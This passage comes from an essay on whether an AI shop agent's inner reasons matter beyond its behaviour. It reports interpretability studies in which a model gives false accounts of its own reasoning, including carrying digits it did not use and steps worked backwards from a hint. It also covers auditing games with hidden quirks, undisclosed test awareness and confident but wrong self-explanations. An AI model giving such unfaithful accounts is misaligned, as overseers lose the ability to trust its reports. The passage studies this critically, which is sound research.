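The argument from behavior assumes that an observer can't look inside the agent. But researchers can look inside a language model by recording its *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing each word. They can then try to identify which patterns of activations stand for which concepts, and which patterns influenced the answer.

Examining a model's internal computation has sometimes exposed a false explanation. Barez and colleagues describe work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 partly by recalling the approximate sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In another case, the model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written steps seemed to lead to 4, but the internal evidence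 showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value, 0.8, that would produce that answer.

A similar analysis of run G might show whether the agent based its decision on the lookup result or on the threat, which the two-by-two table can't show. But the analysis would need to trace what caused the decision. Finding that the model had represented both wouldn't be enough, because any agent that reads the customer's message will probably represent the threat somewhere, even if it then ignores it.

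Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools for reading activations help predict if an edit to a prompt will change a model's behavior. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third breaks them down into labeled features. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the behavior. Access to the tools didn't improve its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever the link between them. The tool that writes descriptions explicitly stated cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

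The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier experiments called *auditing games*, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as keeping a secret word, and investigators try to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that these quirks were easier to find because the training leaves traces that don't fit the conversation. A secret word, for example, shows up in the model's activations even though nobody has mentioned it. Nothing would stand out like this in run G, because the threat appears openly in the customer's message.

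The negative result covers tools that only read activations, not methods that change them and observe what happens. The researchers excluded such interventions because they come close to running the experiment the model was supposed to predict. Better tools may also find links the current ones miss. Still, developers already use internal evidence on questions that nobody can check by editing a prompt, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down. The tools' failure on questions with known answers is a reason to be cautious about those uses.

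Internal evidence about an agent's aims is even harder to interpret. If a pattern of activations represents "complaint", the agent might want to avoid complaints or might only be tracking them. Telling which is true requires assumptions about how the agent turns goals into actions, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Researchers can at least test these assumptions by changing the activations, which they can't do with a human shopkeeper.

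### Does anything matter besides behavior?

A shop owner might reasonably reply that if the agent pays the right customers and refuses the others, its reasons matter no more to the shop than the shopkeeper's reasons mattered to his customers. John Stuart Mill took a similar view of ethics. In a passage Arpaly quotes, he wrote that the motive "has nothing to do with the morality of the action", though it greatly affects our opinion of the person.

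This view is stronger than it may seem, because behavior includes more than what the agent did in one run. It also includes whether the agent would give in to threats on ineligible orders, which the paired test shows without reference to motives. If the shop knew that its agent would make the right decision in every situation it could meet, the agent's reasons would make no practical difference, just as it would be safe to buy from Arpaly's reliable shopkeeper in the world with the invisible hand even though he may not deserve praise.

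Nobody knows how an agent would behave in every situation, so its reasons are useful for predicting what it will do in situations nobody has tested. If a shopkeeper is honest only to protect his reputation, we should expect him to overcharge a tourist who will never come back and can't tell anyone. Years of fair prices for local customers are weak evidence against this. Similarly, an evaluator who suspects that an agent wants to avoid complaints can test it with an ineligible order from a customer who makes a threat, and then with an eligible order from a customer too timid to object.

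But a wrong explanation can do harm. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behavior in their own words, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of new edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. A shop can test any account of its agent's reasons the same way, whether it comes from the agent, an engineer or a tool that reads activations. Someone can use the account to predict what the agent will do in untried cases, and the shop can then run those cases.
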